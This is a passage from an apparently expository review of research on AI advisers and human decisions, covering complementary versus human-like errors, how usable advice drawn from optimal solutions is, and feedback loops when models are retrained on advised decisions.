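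On the unsure cases, accuracy is then *r* times the adviser's accuracy plus (1 − *r*) times the person's own.

Suppose someone is right 40% of the time when unsure. An adviser that is right in 90% of these unsure cases, but contradicts the person in half of the cases where they are confident, has an *r* of 0.5 and raises accuracy in the unsure cases to 65%. An adviser that always repeats the person's answer has an *r* of 1 but leaves that accuracy at 40%. An adviser that is right in 80% of the unsure cases and contradicts the person in only a tenth of the confident ones has an *r* of 0.9 and raises it to 76%.

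The researchers tested this with pictures of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and dog breeds, which they often confuse. The advice went to simulated users, not live participants. These users followed the rule above, with accuracy and confidence estimated from 4,644 human judgements of 500 pictures. Without advice, the simulated users were right 65.1% of the time.

| How the adviser was trained | Adviser alone | Simulated user with advice |
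|---|---|---|
| To agree with people where they are confident | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| To be right where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| To be right on all pictures | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| To maximise the user's final accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switching between the first two models | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The first two advisers are almost equally accurate, but users of the complementary one scored 9 points higher, even under a rule that penalizes an adviser for contradicting confident people.

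Amin and colleagues recommend the switching system, which shows the advice of whichever model is more confident. But it is also by far the most accurate adviser in the table, so some of its advantage may come from accuracy rather than from winning trust. Its users would have gained another 7 points by copying it. The model also assumes that advice has no effect on people who are already confident, so agreeing with their mistakes does no harm in the model. Real people might become surer of a wrong answer when a machine agrees with it.

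### How far current models' mistakes differ from people's

Researchers designed the errors of the advisers described so far. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how much the errors of existing models overlap with people's. They used 3,957 questions of the kind that arise when people oversee AI systems, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe or a model is being deceptive. A vote among three human raters gave the right answer to 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model answered 65.3% correctly.

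Sonnet, people or both were right on 78.0% of the questions. This figure would have been 65.3% if Sonnet's errors had been as human-like as possible, and about 87% if they had been unrelated to people's. Sonnet's errors therefore partly overlapped with people's, but left room for an improvement of more than 12 points over 65.3%. The errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini overlapped more with each other than either model's did with people's, so a human opinion added more than a second model.

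This difference was smaller when people had advice. In one arrangement, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. On questions that Sonnet alone got wrong, their accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% for raters without help. On questions that Sonnet got right, they were 7 points more accurate than raters without help, and their overall accuracy was about the same (61.7%). In a second arrangement, Gemini split each question into parts and suggested answers to most of them. Overall accuracy was higher, at 64.5%, but the pattern was the same. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish cause and effect. The results are still consistent with people coming to share their adviser's mistakes, whatever those mistakes are.

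Picking the right answer was also difficult to automate. The researchers tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and sources, using a program to choose between the human and machine answers. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than with the better source alone.

Another way to use the differences is to withhold the advice. *Beyond AI advice* examines a method in which a person and an AI judge a case independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. The tiebreakers sided with a correct AI in 71% of cases, about twice as often as people took correct advice that contradicted their own judgment. They were worse at rejecting an incorrect AI (47%, against 80% for people who received advice), but the AI was seldom wrong when it disagreed with people. This method would probably do badly with a strongly complementary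 adviser, which is often right where most people are wrong, because the tiebreaker would usually side with the first person.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) provides some evidence that people benefit when an AI adviser differs from them. It reanalysed an earlier dataset of people who stated their confidence before and after seeing an AI's confidence. Across four tasks, people improved more where the AI's predictions contained more information that their own decisions lacked. But there were only four tasks, and they differed in other ways too.

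### Similar strategies

An adviser can also resemble its user in how it approaches a problem. Bao, Danwitz and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration*, using a task in which people repeatedly choose one of ten boxes. Each box gives points that vary around its own hidden average. People have 70 choices per round and must balance exploring unfamiliar boxes against returning to the best one they have found.

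The adviser recommended the box with the highest score *μ + φσ*, where *μ* is the expected payment, *σ* is the remaining uncertainty about it and *φ* is a number that sets how much the adviser explores. The 587 people analysed first played three rounds alone, which revealed how much each tended to explore. They then played three more, either alone or with an adviser whose *φ* was low, medium or high. In simulations, all three versions of the adviser earned about the same (61 to 62 points per choice).

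People preferred an adviser that explored less than they did, and so gave steadier recommendations, to one that explored about as much as they did. Their choices matched those of the most exploratory adviser about 40% less often than those of the least exploratory one. Bao and colleagues suggest that people took consistency as a sign of expertise.

Part of the effect may have been self-reinforcing. The adviser learned only from the boxes people opened, so when someone ignored its suggestion to try an unfamiliar box, it remained uncertain and kept suggesting unfamiliar ones. It would have looked more erratic to that person than it was.

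Average payments rose from 58.9 points without advice to between 60.0 and 60.8 with it, though the gain with the most exploratory adviser was not significant (p = 0.07). Payments did not differ significantly among the three advisers, so people with a less persuasive adviser did not clearly earn less.

*The Impact of Behavioral Similarity on DSS Advice Acceptance* (2022) found a different result on persuasion. In its field experiment, people accepted more advice from a decision support system that behaved like them. The paper reports this effect on acceptance, not whether decisions improved. The tasks may explain the contrast. In the box game, people differed mainly in how randomly they explored, so an adviser that imitated an exploratory user would look aimless. Someone making a complex decision at work may have habits worth recognising in an adviser. Whether people can use a better but unfamiliar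 strategy is a separate question.

### Similar values and reasons

When a question has no correct answer, an adviser can still resemble people in its values. In *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023) asked people to decide dilemmas about allocating donor kidneys. Participants received recommendations from an AI with values similar to theirs, from an AI with dissimilar values, or no recommendations. People who disagreed with the AI changed their decisions more often if its values were similar to theirs, but the dissimilar AI had the larger overall effect.

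The same pattern appeared with human-like and complementary errors, probably for the same reason, since an AI with different values disagrees with people more often. The effect came from the recommendations themselves and did not depend on people perceiving the AI as similar. The dilemmas have no correct answers, so the experiment cannot show whether similar values lead to better decisions.

An adviser may also share a person's reasons but not their conclusion. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation. Three advisers responded to each dilemma. One recommended the option that the person's values favoured, for reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same option for reasons based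 on a competing value. The third used the person's values to argue for the opposite option.

When people were asked which adviser they would consult, they chose the third in 40% of cases, the one that matched both their values and the favoured option in 31%, and the one that matched only the option in 29%. The preference for the third adviser faded when people considered using the same advisers for new tasks. For those tasks, they chose to have no adviser in 12% of cases when it would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act for them.

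Park and colleagues measured which adviser people wanted, not whether they followed its advice, and the dilemmas in the study had no correct answers. They also inferred which option each person favoured from the questionnaire instead of asking what they would do, so some participants who chose the adviser that seemed to oppose them may have agreed with it.

### Similar appearance

A designer can make an adviser look and sound human without changing its recommendations. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), people predicted incomes, reoffending and dating decisions with advice from panels of three AIs, each right 70% of the time. For 88 participants, the AIs had photographs of faces, human names and a conversational tone. The researchers compared these participants with 89 earlier ones who had seen plain panels.

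Giving the AIs faces and names had no significant effect on accuracy or on any measure of reliance in any of the three tasks. Averaged over the tasks, people switched to the panel's majority view only about 2 percentage points more often when the AIs looked human. With about 30 people per task in each group, the study could have missed an effect of several points, but an effect as large as the 17 points from human-like errors is unlikely. People did rate the human-looking panel as more helpful for saving effort in the dating task (4.2 against 3.3 on a scale from 0 to 6).

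## Whether people can use advice drawn from optimal solutions

Correct advice can do people little good, even when they trust the adviser. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes chess players who take a strong program's recommended move and then can't find the moves that should follow it.

The usability of advice is how well a person can understand it, carry it out and build on it. Usability is separate from advice quality and from the similarity of errors. The best move in a chess position has the same quality whoever receives it, but a grandmaster can do more with it than a beginner.

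In the knapsack experiment by Sühr and colleagues, the recommendation was a complete packing, so people could copy it without knowing why it was good. Usability matters more when advice covers only part of a problem and people have to work out the rest, or when they need to learn from the advice because they will later face new problems without it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that such learning deserves more research.

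### One tip for running a kitchen

Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025), in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, tested partial advice with a game about managing a virtual kitchen. Each of four burgers needs chopping, cooking and plating, in that order. The player assigns these tasks to a chef, a sous-chef and a server, and tries to finish in as few time steps as possible. The workers have different strengths, which players discover only by trial and error. Sometimes it is faster to leave a worker idle until a more suitable task comes up.

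In the normal version, people played three rounds with all three workers, and the best possible result was 20 steps. In the disrupted version, they played two rounds with all three workers, then lost the chef and played four more with only the sous-chef and the server. The best possible result without the chef was 34 steps.

First, 355 people played without the tips under test. The researchers then searched their recorded games for the single rule that would have helped most, of the form "in this situation, do that". *Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, derives the method. It relies on a quantity *Q\*(s, a)*, which is the best total score a player can still get after taking action *a* in situation *s*. Every time step costs one point, so *Q\** is minus the number of steps the game will still take if the player makes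 no further mistakes. The estimated gain from a tip is

*average over recorded games of the sum over decisions of [ Q\*(s, action with the tip) − Q\*(s, action the player took) ]*.

Suppose the game will take at least 20 more steps after a player's choice, but would have taken at least 18 if the player had followed the tip. The tip then gets 2 points for that decision. It gets no points for decisions it would not have changed. The algorithm adds up these points for each candidate tip and picks the tip with the highest total.

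The calculation assumes that a tip has little effect on the situations people meet later. If a tip leads people into unfamiliar situations where they make new mistakes, the formula does not count those mistakes. It therefore estimates how good a tip would be for people who otherwise play as they did before, which leaves part of the tip's usability untested.

### Equally good tips with different results

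For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 2,328 other people and randomly gave them the algorithm's tip, one of two alternatives, or no tip.

The first alternative was a tip chosen by players in the first group. After their last round, they each picked the tip they thought would most help others from a list of 13 or 14. The list included the algorithm's tip, but another got the most votes, and the best players favoured the same one as everyone else. Like an imitation-trained adviser, this method recommends what most people would choose.

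The second alternative came from a simpler algorithm that replaced *Q\** with a count of how often an optimal player takes each action in each situation, so it favoured common actions over important ones.

The table gives the results for the last round of the disrupted version, with averages from the *Online Appendix for Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*. The third column measures the tip's quality by the fastest game possible for a player who follows it.

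| Tip | Origin | Fastest possible game | Average game | Players who reached 34 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34 steps | 37.8 steps | under 1% |
| "Server should cook twice" | Algorithm | 34 steps | 37.1 steps | 19% |
| "Sous-chef should plate twice" | Count of optimal actions | 34 steps | 38.4 steps | under 1% |
| "Server should cook once" | Other players | 35 steps | 37.6 steps | under 1% |

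The algorithm's tip and the count-based tip are equally good by this measure, because an optimal player follows both. Yet people with the count-based tip took more than one step longer than people with the algorithm's tip, and did worse than people with no tip. So advice taken directly from optimal behaviour can lower performance. Bastani and colleagues suggest that the count-based tip failed because plating comes late in the game, after most of the important decisions. Cooking is the bottleneck, and having the server do more of it frees the sous-chef to plate.

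The algorithm's tip saved only about 0.7 steps on average compared with no tip, which is about a fifth of the distance to the optimum. It saved half a step more than the players' tip, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.006). The strongest evidence for the algorithm's tip is that 19% of people who received it played perfectly, while almost nobody else did. In the easier normal version, 35% of people with the algorithm's tip played perfectly, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups.

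According to the paper, people consistently did better with the players' tips than with no tip. The appendix supports this for the disrupted version, but in the last normal round, people with the players' tip ("strategically leave some workers idle") took slightly more steps than people without one (24.1 against 23.9).

### Following a tip and making it work

The best tip for the disrupted kitchen is that the server and the sous-chef should cook two burgers each, which leaves the sous-chef more time for other tasks. That benefit is hard to see in advance, and the tip sounds wrong because the server cooks more slowly. One participant noted that the server takes 12 steps to cook a burger and the sous-chef only 8. The even split therefore takes 40 steps of cooking, compared with 36 if the sous-chef cooks three and the server one. People had also just played two rounds in which the server should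 never cook.

Only 24% of people followed the tip drawn from the optimal solution in the first round after the chef left, rising to 48% later. The players' tip, to let the server cook once, had 83% to 88% of people following it, but people with no tip did the same about as often, so the high rate mostly reflects what people would have done anyway. A company that chose between the tips by how often workers followed them would have picked the less useful one.

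Low compliance can explain the small average gain. The algorithm predicted that its tip would save players 1.8 steps on average. If the tip saved that much for everyone who followed it and nothing for the rest, compliance of 24% to 48% would produce an average gain of 0.4 to 0.9 steps. The actual gains over the four rounds fell in the same range. This is only a rough check, since people who follow a tip may be better players to begin with.

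People given the algorithm's tip, unlike those given the count-based tip, also adopted parts of the best strategy that nobody had told them about, such as having the sous-chef plate twice and the server chop once. The researchers take this as evidence that a good tip helps people discover more for themselves. But some of these changes may follow automatically from the tip, because a server who spends 24 steps cooking has less time for chopping and plating, so the sous-chef has to do more of both.

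In a follow-up with 1,496 people, the researchers tried to raise compliance. They paid one group the maximum bonus for following the tip in the first two disrupted rounds, told a second that most of the best players used it, and did both for a third. By the last round, compliance was 18% higher in the first group, 8% higher in the second and 13% higher in the third than among people who got only the tip. Average games were 0.4 steps shorter in the first group, 0.2 steps longer in the second and practically unchanged in the third.

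The researchers conclude that getting more people to follow the advice may not improve performance. But if the increases in compliance are in percentage points, and each additional person who followed the advice saved the predicted 1.8 steps, the groups would have saved only 0.1 to 0.3 steps on average. The results have standard errors of about 0.2 steps, so the experiment was too small to detect such savings reliably.

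A fourth group got the players' tip first, as a halfway step towards the algorithm's counterintuitive tip, which they got later. This did not meaningfully raise compliance by the end. Introducing an optimal strategy more gently may only delay its use.

### Why people pass over a good tip

In *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, Lee and Sinchaisri examined comments from 247 people who had received the algorithm's tip. Some treated it as a rule and looked for a way to make it work. Others took it as a hint that the server should cook more, tried it as an experiment, or ignored it. A few who ignored it at first came back to it after getting stuck.

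The researchers then had 60 new people play with the tip and asked what had kept them from using it:

| Reason | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| It seemed counterintuitive | 65% |
| Following it led to bad results | 57% |
| They worried about losing pay while trying it | 57% |
| It was hard to work out how to apply it | 47% |
| They lost track of how often the server had cooked | 38% |
| They weren't sure what it meant | 25% |

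Lee and Sinchaisri separate reasons that concern trust, such as bad results, from those that concern usability, such as not knowing how to apply the tip, but one can cause the other. Someone who follows a good tip but plays the rest of the game badly may get a bad result, blame the tip and drop it. In the first study, one player had the server cook twice in all four rounds and finished in 34, 36, 34 and 34 steps. Another did so in three rounds but never finished in under 40 steps, and so had little reason to believe that the tip was optimal.

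People who found the tip counterintuitive, hard to apply or harmful were less likely to plan to use it in the last three rounds (correlations between −0.26 and −0.46). These are correlations among 60 people, so they don't show which reason matters most. People's plans also predicted their behaviour poorly. In the first two disrupted rounds, people who planned to follow the tip were not significantly more likely to do so, and in the last two the correlation between planning to follow it and following it was only about 0.3.

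Dislike of computer advice is unlikely to explain the low compliance, because participants in the main experiment did not know whether their tip came from an algorithm or from people. In a pilot with 90 people, Bastani and colleagues told half that the tip came from an AI algorithm. Compliance did not fall, though so small a sample could have missed a moderate effect.

### A machine's strategy without the machine

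A demonstration shows people every move and the result, while a one-line tip leaves them to work out most of the strategy. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could learn a machine's strategy from demonstrations and then teach it to others.

In one game, 1,155 people made ten moves through a network, gaining or losing points with each move. They could see only the moves available from where they stood. Players who always took the best immediate reward could earn up to 2,000 points, from ten moves worth 200 each. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points first to reach moves worth 400, which could earn 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650 points.

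A computer program found this strategy by trial and error after about five minutes of training. It learned only from the points, with no human games to imitate.

The researchers organised players into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight. Half of the populations were entirely human, while in the other half machines took three of the eight places in the first generation. Each player in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the generation before and chose one to learn from. The learner watched that player solve four networks, copied the moves and then tried each network alone. The learner then solved four new networks as demonstrations for the next generation. Learners knew that some players might be machines but not which ones.

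In the generation that could learn from machines directly, 90% of people chose to learn from one. They earned about 405 more points per network than people in the human-only populations. Three generations later, people who had never seen a machine play were still 229 points ahead. Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the machines' strategy, and four others learned it from that person.

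Every network was new to the people solving it, so they could not have succeeded by memorising moves. About 40% of learners in the populations that began with machines also described in their own words the strategy of accepting losses, compared with 2% in human-only populations. This is good evidence that many of them understood the strategy well enough to use it elsewhere.

The strategy survived to the last generation in nine of the 15 populations. The researchers counted it as surviving if the best of the eight players averaged more than 2,000 points, so most people in a "surviving" population could have been playing without it.

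### When a strategy gets lost

In a computer simulation by Brinkmann and colleagues, learners preserved a hard-to-find strategy if they copied it reliably and chose the most successful player to learn from. If they chose someone to learn from at random, having machines in the first generation made no lasting difference.

Pilot games with human players support the idea that machine advice helps in a middle range of difficulty. People found the best strategy without a machine when it was simple, but could not learn it and pass it on when it required a long and exact sequence of moves.

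Chance probably also matters in such small groups. If only one of the eight players still uses the strategy, each learner has a three-in-eight chance of not being offered that player as a model. Learners who choose that player may still fail to learn the strategy. The researchers expect larger populations to lose fewer strategies, because they contain more people who can learn a difficult one and demonstrate it.

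Both this strategy and the kitchen tip involved doing something that looked like a mistake, but people adopted the machine's strategy much more readily. One likely reason is that they could see how well its users scored before deciding. That can't be the only reason, since telling kitchen players that the best players used the tip raised compliance by only 8%. Watching complete solutions may have helped more, because people didn't have to work out how the strange first moves fit with the rest. The two games differ in too many ways to be sure, but giving some kitchen players the tip and others a recording of a perfect game could settle it.

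People may be unable to learn anything from some optimal solutions. Brinkmann and colleagues contrast a superhuman Go program with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Go players appear to have improved by studying the program. AlphaFold's predictions are extremely useful, but the researchers think they have not yet given scientists new intuitions. People can still benefit from copying such advice, as long as they keep access to the system.

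### Chess programs built for weaker partners

If people can't follow an optimal strategy, a designer could build an adviser that avoids moves its user wouldn't know how to follow up. Hamade and colleagues tested this idea in chess, but used computer programs in place of human partners.

The strong program was Leela, an open-source relative of DeepMind's AlphaZero. The weak one was Maia, which learned to imitate players at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site. They played as a team in two formats. In one, a coin flip before each turn decided which program moved. In the other, called hand and brain, Leela named a type of piece, such as a knight, and Maia chose the move.

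The researchers built three partners for Maia and played each team against a team of Leela and Maia. All three teams with the new partners won more than half of the points in both formats. The best result with coin flips was 66.5%, for a program that looked two moves ahead and allowed for Maia making either move. The same program scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess.

The chess engine made slightly weaker moves than Leela to get better positions for its partner, Maia. Its moves lowered the chance of winning by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for Leela's. But its partner's moves lowered it by an average of 3.4 points, compared with 4.2 when Maia was partnered with Leela.

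The result is limited as evidence about advice, because a team-mate who takes over after a coin flip has to continue from the position on the board, but someone who receives advice can reject it. Part of the winning program's advantage also came from setting traps for the opposing team's Maia, which has no counterpart when a doctor or a recruiter gets a recommendation.

Hand and brain is closer to advice, because the strong program only narrows the choice of moves. The best partner in that format scored about 60%, but its piece choices led its own Maia to play slightly worse moves than Maia would have chosen alone. Much of its success seems to have come from positions in which the opponents made mistakes. A high score in this format is therefore weak evidence of usable advice.

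A human-like adviser may resemble its partner and be easy to follow, yet still be too weak to help. When Maia chose both the piece and the move, it scored only 40% against Leela and Maia.

The benefit also depended on how well the program was matched to its partner. When the look-ahead program used a general model of players at a similar level and was paired with programs imitating 23 individual people, its median score fell to 53.3%, though it still won significantly with 18 of them. Programs designed for Maia lost when their partner was an equally weak program with a very different style. The researchers propose testing with human players next.

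### Choosing among equally good solutions

The specially built chess programs gave up some playing strength to suit their partners. When a problem has several optimal solutions, the adviser may not have to give up any performance, because it can recommend the solution that people find easiest.

In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) studied which optimal solutions people find easier to understand. The task, related to the knapsack problem, was to pack as much total size as possible into several bins. Suppose the bins have sizes 10 and 6, and the items have sizes 6, 5, 4 and 1. One solution puts 6 and 4 in the large bin and 5 and 1 in the small one. Another puts 5, 4 and 1 in the large bin and 6 in the small one. Both solutions fill the bins completely.

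The main study collected 1,668 judgements from 73 people, who saw two optimal solutions side by side and chose the one that was easier to understand. Three properties predicted their choices:

- **Closeness to a greedy method.** This method fills the largest bin first and always adds the largest item that fits. It produces the first solution in the example, and three items would have to change bins to reach the second.
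- **Simple bins.** A bin is simpler if it holds few items and is nearly full or nearly empty.
- **Visual order.** A display is easier to read if it lists bins and items by size.

A typical difference (one standard deviation) in one of these properties made people 8, 6 and 9 percentage points less likely to choose the more complex solution, respectively. Together, the three explained only about 8% of the variation in people's choices, so much of what makes a solution easy to understand remains unknown.

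Improving the visual order never lowers a solution's quality, because the program only sorts the display. Choosing the simplest of several optimal solutions doesn't lower quality either, though finding them takes computing time. But the researchers built every problem in their study to have at least two optimal solutions, and many other problems have only one, such as the small knapsack case with items A, B and C.

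People like solutions that resemble the greedy method, but the problems they find hardest are the ones where that method fails. Choosing among tied solutions therefore helps least on the problems where people most need advice, and the trade-off between quality and usability remains on those problems.

An adviser could instead recommend a slightly worse solution that people understand better. Pegler and colleagues leave that trade-off to future work. They measured which solutions people preferred, not whether people could use or adapt them. The kitchen experiment included one such compromise, letting the server cook once, which makes the best possible game only one step longer. Most people were willing to do this, but they still finished later on average than people given the optimal tip, even though most of those people did not follow it.

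## What happens when models are retrained on decisions they influenced

In most experiments so far, the adviser stayed the same throughout. But companies usually update their models, and the new training data then include decisions people made with the old model's help.

Sühr and colleagues describe a healthcare company that trains a model on its doctors' diagnoses and gives it to the doctors. Their next diagnoses reflect the model's advice as well as their own judgement. The company trains a second model on those diagnoses, gives it to the doctors, and repeats the process. The second model can learn from the doctors' corrections of the first model's mistakes, but it can also learn new mistakes that the doctors made because the first model misled them.

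### Stable points

Let *qₜ* be the quality of the model in round *t*, and *R* the response curve. Sühr and colleagues assume that each model learns only from the previous round's decisions and reproduces them perfectly. A new model is then exactly as good as people were with the old one:

*qₜ₊₁ = R(qₜ) = qₜ + δ(qₜ)*.

A stable point is a level of model performance that retraining no longer changes. It occurs where *δ* is zero, which is where the response curve meets the diagonal. Where the curve is above the diagonal, people improve on the advice and the next model is better, and where it is below, people do worse than the advice and the next model is worse.

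Sühr and colleagues prove that if people always do at least as well as the advice they get, quality never falls from one round to the next, and the loop eventually reaches a stable point.

In the proof, people's performance can't fall from one round to the next, because each new model is as good as the assisted people of the previous round, and people do at least as well as the new model. Performance also can't exceed that of the optimal answer, so if the company ignores differences below some minimum size, only a limited number of improvements are possible. With a minimum of one percentage point, a model that starts at 72% can improve at most 28 times.

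The harm proposition covers the opposite case, in which people never do better than the advice. Quality then never rises, and the loop stops somewhere at or above the worst possible level.

Neither proposition determines the level of quality at which the loop stops. People who copy every recommendation meet both conditions, since they do exactly as well as the advice. Every level of quality is then stable, so retraining a 70% model always produces another 70% model.

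A real response curve may be above the diagonal in some places and below it in others. If it has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal at least once and may do so several times. Suppose people are 75% accurate with a 75% accurate adviser, and each point of change in the adviser's accuracy changes theirs by 1.5 points, within limits of 60% and 90%. If the first model is 74% accurate, people's accuracy is 73.5%, then 72.8% after retraining, and eventually 60%. If the first model is 76% accurate, the sequence is 76.5%, 77.3%, and eventually 90%. A 2-point difference between first models can therefore become a 30-point difference in people's accuracy.

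For the curve to be that steep, people would have to follow better advisers more readily. If they accept advice at fixed rates and their errors are unrelated to the adviser's, then unless they accept all of it, the slope is below 1 and there is only one stable point. In the earlier example of people who are right 60% of the time on their own, that point is at about 71% accuracy.

### Predictions that change what they predict

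*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced a framework for studying predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank retrains its model on the new outcomes, its predictions change, and so do the interest rates.

Perdomo and colleagues write *D(θ)* for the data that result from using a model with parameters *θ*. Retraining picks

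*θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ)*.

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if its loss on the data it produces is at least as low as any other model's loss would be on the data that other model would produce. A simplified version of one of the paper's examples shows how these properties differ.

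A coin lands heads 70% of the time if the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.2 points. A forecast of 70% makes the true chance 74%. Retraining changes the forecast to 74%, then 74.8%, and it settles at 75%, where the forecast is exactly right. But a forecast of 83% has a slightly lower average squared error (0.183 against 0.188) because it makes the coin more predictable, even though the forecast is too high and the coin lands heads only 77% of the time.

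*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) restates the conditions under which retraining is sure to converge to a single stable point. The loss must be γ-strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least γ everywhere, and β-jointly smooth, which limits how fast its slope can change. The data's sensitivity *ε*, the most they can shift per unit of change in the model, must satisfy

*ε < γ/β*.

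Roughly, the data must depend weakly enough on the model that each round of retraining changes the model less than the round before. In the coin example, each change is a fifth the size of the previous one. Neural networks' losses are generally not strongly convex, so this theorem does not guarantee that retraining the knapsack models would converge.

Retraining can also converge to a poor model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that in some problems it converges to a single stable point with the highest performative loss of any model.

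*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that when people act on a threshold, there may be no stable point, meaning no prediction that stays accurate once people act on it. Suppose a hospital treats everyone whose predicted risk is at least 50%, and treatment lowers the true risk from 80% to 20%. If the model predicts 80%, patients are treated, and the new data have a risk of 20%. The retrained model then predicts 20%, so nobody gets treatment and the risk returns to 80%.

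Sühr and colleagues adapted the framework to advice. A diagnosis can change which disease the doctor records, but not which disease the patient already has. They therefore hold the truth fixed and measure each model against it, so they can say whether one stable point is better than another.

### From 72% to 92%

A straight line through the two ends of the knapsack results illustrates how the loop could run. With the worst model, at 71.7%, people reached 89.4%. With the best, at 92.0%, they reached 92.6%. The line is

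*R(q) = 89.4 + 0.158 × (q − 71.7)*,

with all quantities in percent. Sühr and colleagues did not fit this line. Their own curve joins all six measured points.

| Round | Model | People with its advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.7% | 89.4% |
| 2 | 89.4% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 92.2% | 92.6% |
| 4 | 92.6% | 92.7% |

The loop settles near 92.7%. Because the line is so flat, each round removes about 84% of the remaining distance.

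The model's accuracy rises by 21 points, but the whole loop raises people's accuracy by less than 2 points from the 90.9% they reached without advice. The first model's quality also makes little difference. If it had perfectly copied people's unaided answers, it would have started at 90.9%, and its users would have reached 92.4%.

Sühr and colleagues conclude that a company could deploy a model worse than people and still converge to about 92%. Their argument needs four assumptions:

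1. People do better than every model between 72% and 92%.
2. Each new model is as good as the people who used the previous one.
3. People would respond to models trained on human answers as they responded to the models in the experiment, which learned from optimal solutions.
4. People's response depends only on how good the model is.

The researchers never ran a retraining round, and no participant received advice from a model trained on human answers.

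### Whether people improve on every model

The evidence for improvement is very strong with the worst models but weak with the best ones. With the best model, the gain was 0.5 points (p = 0.46). Sühr and colleagues call this a stable point because they could not distinguish the gain from zero.

But the p-value for this non-significant gain implies a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 1.8. Redrawing the line for those two values moves the stable point to about 91% or 94%, and 91% is almost exactly what people achieved without advice. The presumed stable point is also at the very edge of the tested range.

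The result also depends on how quality is measured. Users of the best model still found the optimal packing significantly more often than the model did, so the optimality rate had no stable point in the tested range. A model trained on these users' packings could still have found the optimum more often, even if the average value had stopped changing.

The improvement proposition also requires its condition to hold on every problem, not just on average, and the experiment can't meet that requirement. When a recommendation is already optimal, people can't improve on it, and if even one person submits something worse, the average falls below the advice. The rise to 92% is therefore based on the measured averages, not on the proposition.

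### Whether the next model keeps the gains

Perfect copying is a strong assumption, and the experiment's models did not achieve it. They learned from optimal packings, but their recommendations averaged 72% to 92% of the best value. Sühr and colleagues wanted models of varying quality, so a company trying to build the best model it could might do better. But it would lack the prior knowledge about the problem that they gave their models.

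Sühr and colleagues represent imperfect learning by tilting the diagonal. If the new model is worse than the people it learned from, each round loses some of their improvement. The table shows this effect for the straight line, under the assumption that each model keeps a fixed share of the quality of its training data.

| Share of quality kept | Model settles at | People settle at |
|---|---|---|
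| 100% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| 95% | 87.3% | 91.9% |
| 90% | 81.9% | 91.0% |
| 80% | 71.5% | 89.4% |

At 90%, people end up no better than without advice (90.9%), and at 80% they end up slightly worse. Sühr and colleagues warn that imperfect learning may require more rounds, but on this line the greater problem is that the loop settles at a lower level.

Because of the same flat curve, people lose only about 3 points in the last row, while the model loses 21. For the same reason, if chance in training made one model 5 points worse than the last, its users' performance would fall by less than a point.

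Imperfect copying can also help, because a model that recommends what most people chose drops the mistakes that only a minority makes.

### Whether optimal labels can stand in for human ones

In a real retraining loop, the model would learn the mistakes that people made in the previous round, and people facing similar problems would probably make many of them again. The six models in the experiment were not trained on human mistakes, so people may have found the models' errors easier to correct.

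The experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues partly supports this concern, since people seem to have gained less from human-like advisers than from equally accurate complementary ones. If the same holds for packing, the curve for models trained on human answers would be closer to the diagonal than the measured curve, and the stable point would be lower.

The three-item knapsack shows how retraining can keep producing the same bad advice. As before, 70 of 100 people pack A, the other 30 pack B and C, and a model trained on their choices recommends A. Suppose nobody can see the values, as with diagnoses, and a third of the people who would have packed B and C switch to A. Now 80 people pack A, and the next model recommends A again. If each round brings new people with the same habits, these results repeat. The model's recommendation achieves 67% of the best value, and people average 73%, compared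 with the 77% they would have reached without advice.

Sühr and colleagues think models trained on human feedback are unlikely to develop as theirs did, and present their experiment as a proof of concept.

### Whether quality alone sets the response

The experiment tested only one model at each level of quality, and *Beyond Accuracy* suggests that equally accurate models can affect people very differently.

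People may also change as they use an adviser. The retraining formula assumes that they respond to a model of a given quality the same way in round ten as in round one. If they gradually adopt the adviser's tendencies, the response curve changes from round to round.

### A bias that grew in the model and then in its users

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested how people and AI influence each other's judgements. They showed 50 people pictures of 12 faces, with each picture shown for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the pictures were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

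The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 judgements. It labelled 65% of new pictures "more sad", so the bias had grown from 3 points to 15.

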